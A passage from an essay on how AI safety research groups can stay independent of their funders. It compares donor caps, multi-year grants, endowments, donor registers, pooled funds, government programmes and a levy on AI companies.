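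None of the four rules excludes money from rich investors outside the AI companies. The GTR AI Safety Fund shows why a group might want it. The fund's founder, Jan Beckers, also founded the investment firm BIT Capital. He has committed €50 million, or about €7–17 million a year. The fund accepts proposals of one to three pages from anywhere in the world and aims to respond within 21 days. Its parent foundation has supported groups including Apollo Research and the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

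Lisa Beckers, Jan's sister and the foundation's manager, called for "more independent capital" when the fund opened. The money is independent in that it doesn't come from an AI company or the field's largest donors. But Jan Beckers, as a technology investor, may own AI shares, and a group that relied on the fund would depend on one family. Applicants could ask him which AI companies he has invested in, as they could ask any large donor.

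### Several funders, or a limit on each

FAR AI, a research nonprofit that also runs events for the field, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR AI argues that this mix helps it stay independent while working with AI companies and governments.

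The five supporters are partly linked, because Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, alongside the AI companies. The announcement gives no amount for any of the five. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR AI in 2025, about 3% of the total, so the shares are probably very unequal. If one supporter had promised $24 million, FAR AI would rely on it as heavily as Millrace does on its main donor.

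A cap would prevent that. Suppose an organisation gets $3 million a year from one donor and $1 million from others, and decides that nobody may supply more than 25% of its budget:

1. The other donors' $1 million must now make up at least 75% of the total.
2. The largest possible budget is therefore $1 million ÷ 0.75, or about $1.33 million.
3. The main donor can give only $333,000, and the organisation loses two-thirds of its $4 million budget.

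To keep its $4 million budget, the organisation would need $2 million from new donors, and the main donor would still have to cut his gift to $1 million. To keep his full $3 million, it would have to grow to $12 million and find another $8 million. A looser cap costs much less:

| Cap | Budget without new donors | New money needed to keep $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.33m | $2.0m |
| 33% | $1.50m | $1.7m |
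| 50% | $2.00m | $1.0m |
| 60% | $2.50m | $0.6m |

The whole field could not adopt a 25% cap without shrinking. Under the cap, Coefficient could give at most a third as much as all other funders combined. On Manifund's forecasts for 2026, it would give about $284 million instead of $1 billion, and the field would lose almost 40% of its money. New groups would suffer most, because their first grant often makes up their whole budget. A cap would make more sense for an established evaluator given several years' notice.

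Any cap on one funder's share of a group's budget also has to count money given through intermediaries. Tallinn could give a group 20% of its budget directly, 20% through SFF and 20% through Lightcone Commons. No single grant would exceed a 20% cap, but he would be supplying 60% of the budget.

New donors are more useful if they disagree with the old ones, and adding such donors does more to address selection than any other safeguard. In October 2025, ten foundations promised $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI, and planned to put some of it into a pooled fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence*. These foundations are interested in how AI affects ordinary people, so they might fund the wage study that Millrace's first grantmaker turned down.

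### Longer grants and endowments

A multi-year unrestricted gift reduces the pressure to please a donor before each renewal. Millrace's donor could promise three years of funding ($7.2 million) and add another year every January. If a finding angered him and he stopped adding years, Millrace would have about two years to replace him. However, the donor would have to set aside more money in advance and could do little if the director turned out to be bad at her job. The biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded for five years at a time produced more highly cited papers, but also more failures.

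Donors should pay in advance if they can. Many of the FTX Future Fund's grantees had promises from a donor who turned out to have no money.

An endowment lasts longer but costs far more. If Millrace spent 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $75 million to cover its $3 million budget. That is more than SFF recommended for 114 organisations in 2026. Many people in the field expect the most dangerous period to come within a decade or two and would find it hard to justify leaving so much money invested. A fund designed to run out after ten years would cost about $25 million and give Millrace most of the same freedom.

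An endowed organisation no longer has to persuade anyone that its work is useful, so its board would need to commission outside reviews. If the endowment held an ordinary stock market fund, Millrace would also own small stakes in the listed companies whose models it tested.

### Registers, recusal and editorial control

A good public register would list each donor, the amount, the date and whether the donor has a large stake in an AI company. The campaign group PauseAI says it publishes how much its donors gave. METR's list of donors leaves out the amounts. Publishing amounts takes little work, but it could put off an engineer who wants to support a campaign against her own employer. A group could check such donors privately and let its board decide whether to accept the money, but outsiders would then have to trust the board.

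Registers don't improve the work itself. In an experiment with a jar of coins, advisers exaggerated more after the researchers disclosed the advisers' financial interest. Readers also need to know what to do with the information. A register is most useful to someone who is about to check the work or compare it with research funded by other donors.

Bak-Coleman notes that the medical journals' standard policy on conflicts of interest is about a page long, so good rules need not be complicated. Recusal works best when an organisation can easily find a replacement. At SFF, about half of the evaluators have typically had to stand aside when Lightcone applied, which left fewer people to judge a large application. A grantmaker could let recused evaluators answer factual questions in writing but not score the application.

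Barring funders from editorial control, as Transluce does, costs almost nothing, and every organisation that publishes research should do it. This rule would not have helped with Millrace's finding about its donor's company, because the donor never asked the director to change anything.

### Pools and the sale of shares

A pool can hide which donor's money went to which group. If ten donors fund Millrace through a pool and nobody knows how the pool matched donors to grants, Millrace's director can't easily favour one of them. The pool can still publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders lose less information than if it hid its donors altogether.

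The pool's manager also has to stay independent. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says that the Meridian Institute, the fund's first manager, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The companies' own Forum has managed the fund directly since then. A contract could have named a backup outside manager.

Donors can deal with their conflicts of interest by selling their AI shares. A foundation with $8 billion of Anthropic shares could announce that it would sell an eighth of them every three months. It would have none left after two years, and nobody could accuse it of timing a sale to avoid a grantee's bad news. If the price then rose by 50%, the foundation would have missed out on up to $4 billion for its grants. Promising the shares to charity costs less, but it does less to reduce the conflict because the donor still wants the gift to be valuable. Coefficient's policy of giving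 away its shares in safety companies goes further, since Coefficient doesn't choose how to spend the proceeds.

### Government grants

Governments can pay for safety research without owning shares in AI companies, but they have interests of their own. The American programme AI Forge funds research on interpreting AI systems, keeping control of them, and making them harder to attack. DARPA (2026) says the programme should help ensure that secure and reliable systems drive "American AI dominance". GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 13 sponsors, 11 of which are military or intelligence bodies.

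These sponsors have good reason to want honest results, because soldiers could die if a military AI system fails. They have less reason to pay for research on whether the United States should slow down, or on how the armed forces might misuse AI. A researcher who relied on AI Forge would be freer to criticise Anthropic than to criticise the Pentagon. AI companies also have some involvement, as NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum in which industry, universities and government jointly identify, fund and manage the research.

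AI Forge would be a poor replacement for Millrace's donor. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can submit one short proposal per round. Millrace could join only as a university's partner, and it would soon have to look for money again because awards last just a year. But AI Forge normally requires researchers to release their results under open licences, which makes the work easier for others to check.

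The programme has almost no record to judge. In August 2026 it listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Its second round of proposals closed in November.

Britain's programme is open to more people, because the AI Security Institute offers grants of up to £200,000 per project to researchers anywhere in the world. But the institute depends on ministers, who renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and could also change its priorities or cut its budget. Private donors can lose interest just as suddenly, so government money is most useful to a group that also has other funders.

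### A levy on AI companies

A levy would make AI companies pay for independent work without letting them choose who does it. If a law set the rate at 0.1% of revenue, a company with $50 billion of revenue would pay $50 million a year, whatever evaluators said about its models. Nvidia, by contrast, has promised $250 million worth of computing for British research. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that Nvidia would provide it through its own cloud partners and that the two sides have not agreed anything yet. Nvidia could still withdraw the offer, and researchers can't use computing power to pay salaries.

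The Gujarat experiment supports paying evaluators from a central pool, but it didn't test a levy. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the factories never had to pay for auditors they hadn't chosen. AI companies would probably lobby for a lower rate and for seats on the board that distributed the money. Politicians might also spend the money on something else. A law could reduce these risks by giving board members long fixed terms and barring anyone who recently worked for an AI company or owns shares in one.

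Evaluators would also have a slight financial interest in the industry's growth, because the pool would rise and fall with the industry's revenue. If a damaging report cut a company's revenue by 10%, its $50 million contribution to the pool would shrink by $5 million. Any single evaluator would bear only a small part of that loss, and a reserve could cover the shortfall in a bad year.

A levy could easily pay for evaluations, but replacing philanthropy would take much more. Matching the $1 billion that Manifund expects from Coefficient in 2026 would take a 1% levy on $100 billion in revenue. Legislators might accept that, but they would be unlikely to let the money go to groups that campaign against their policies, so those groups would still need private donors.
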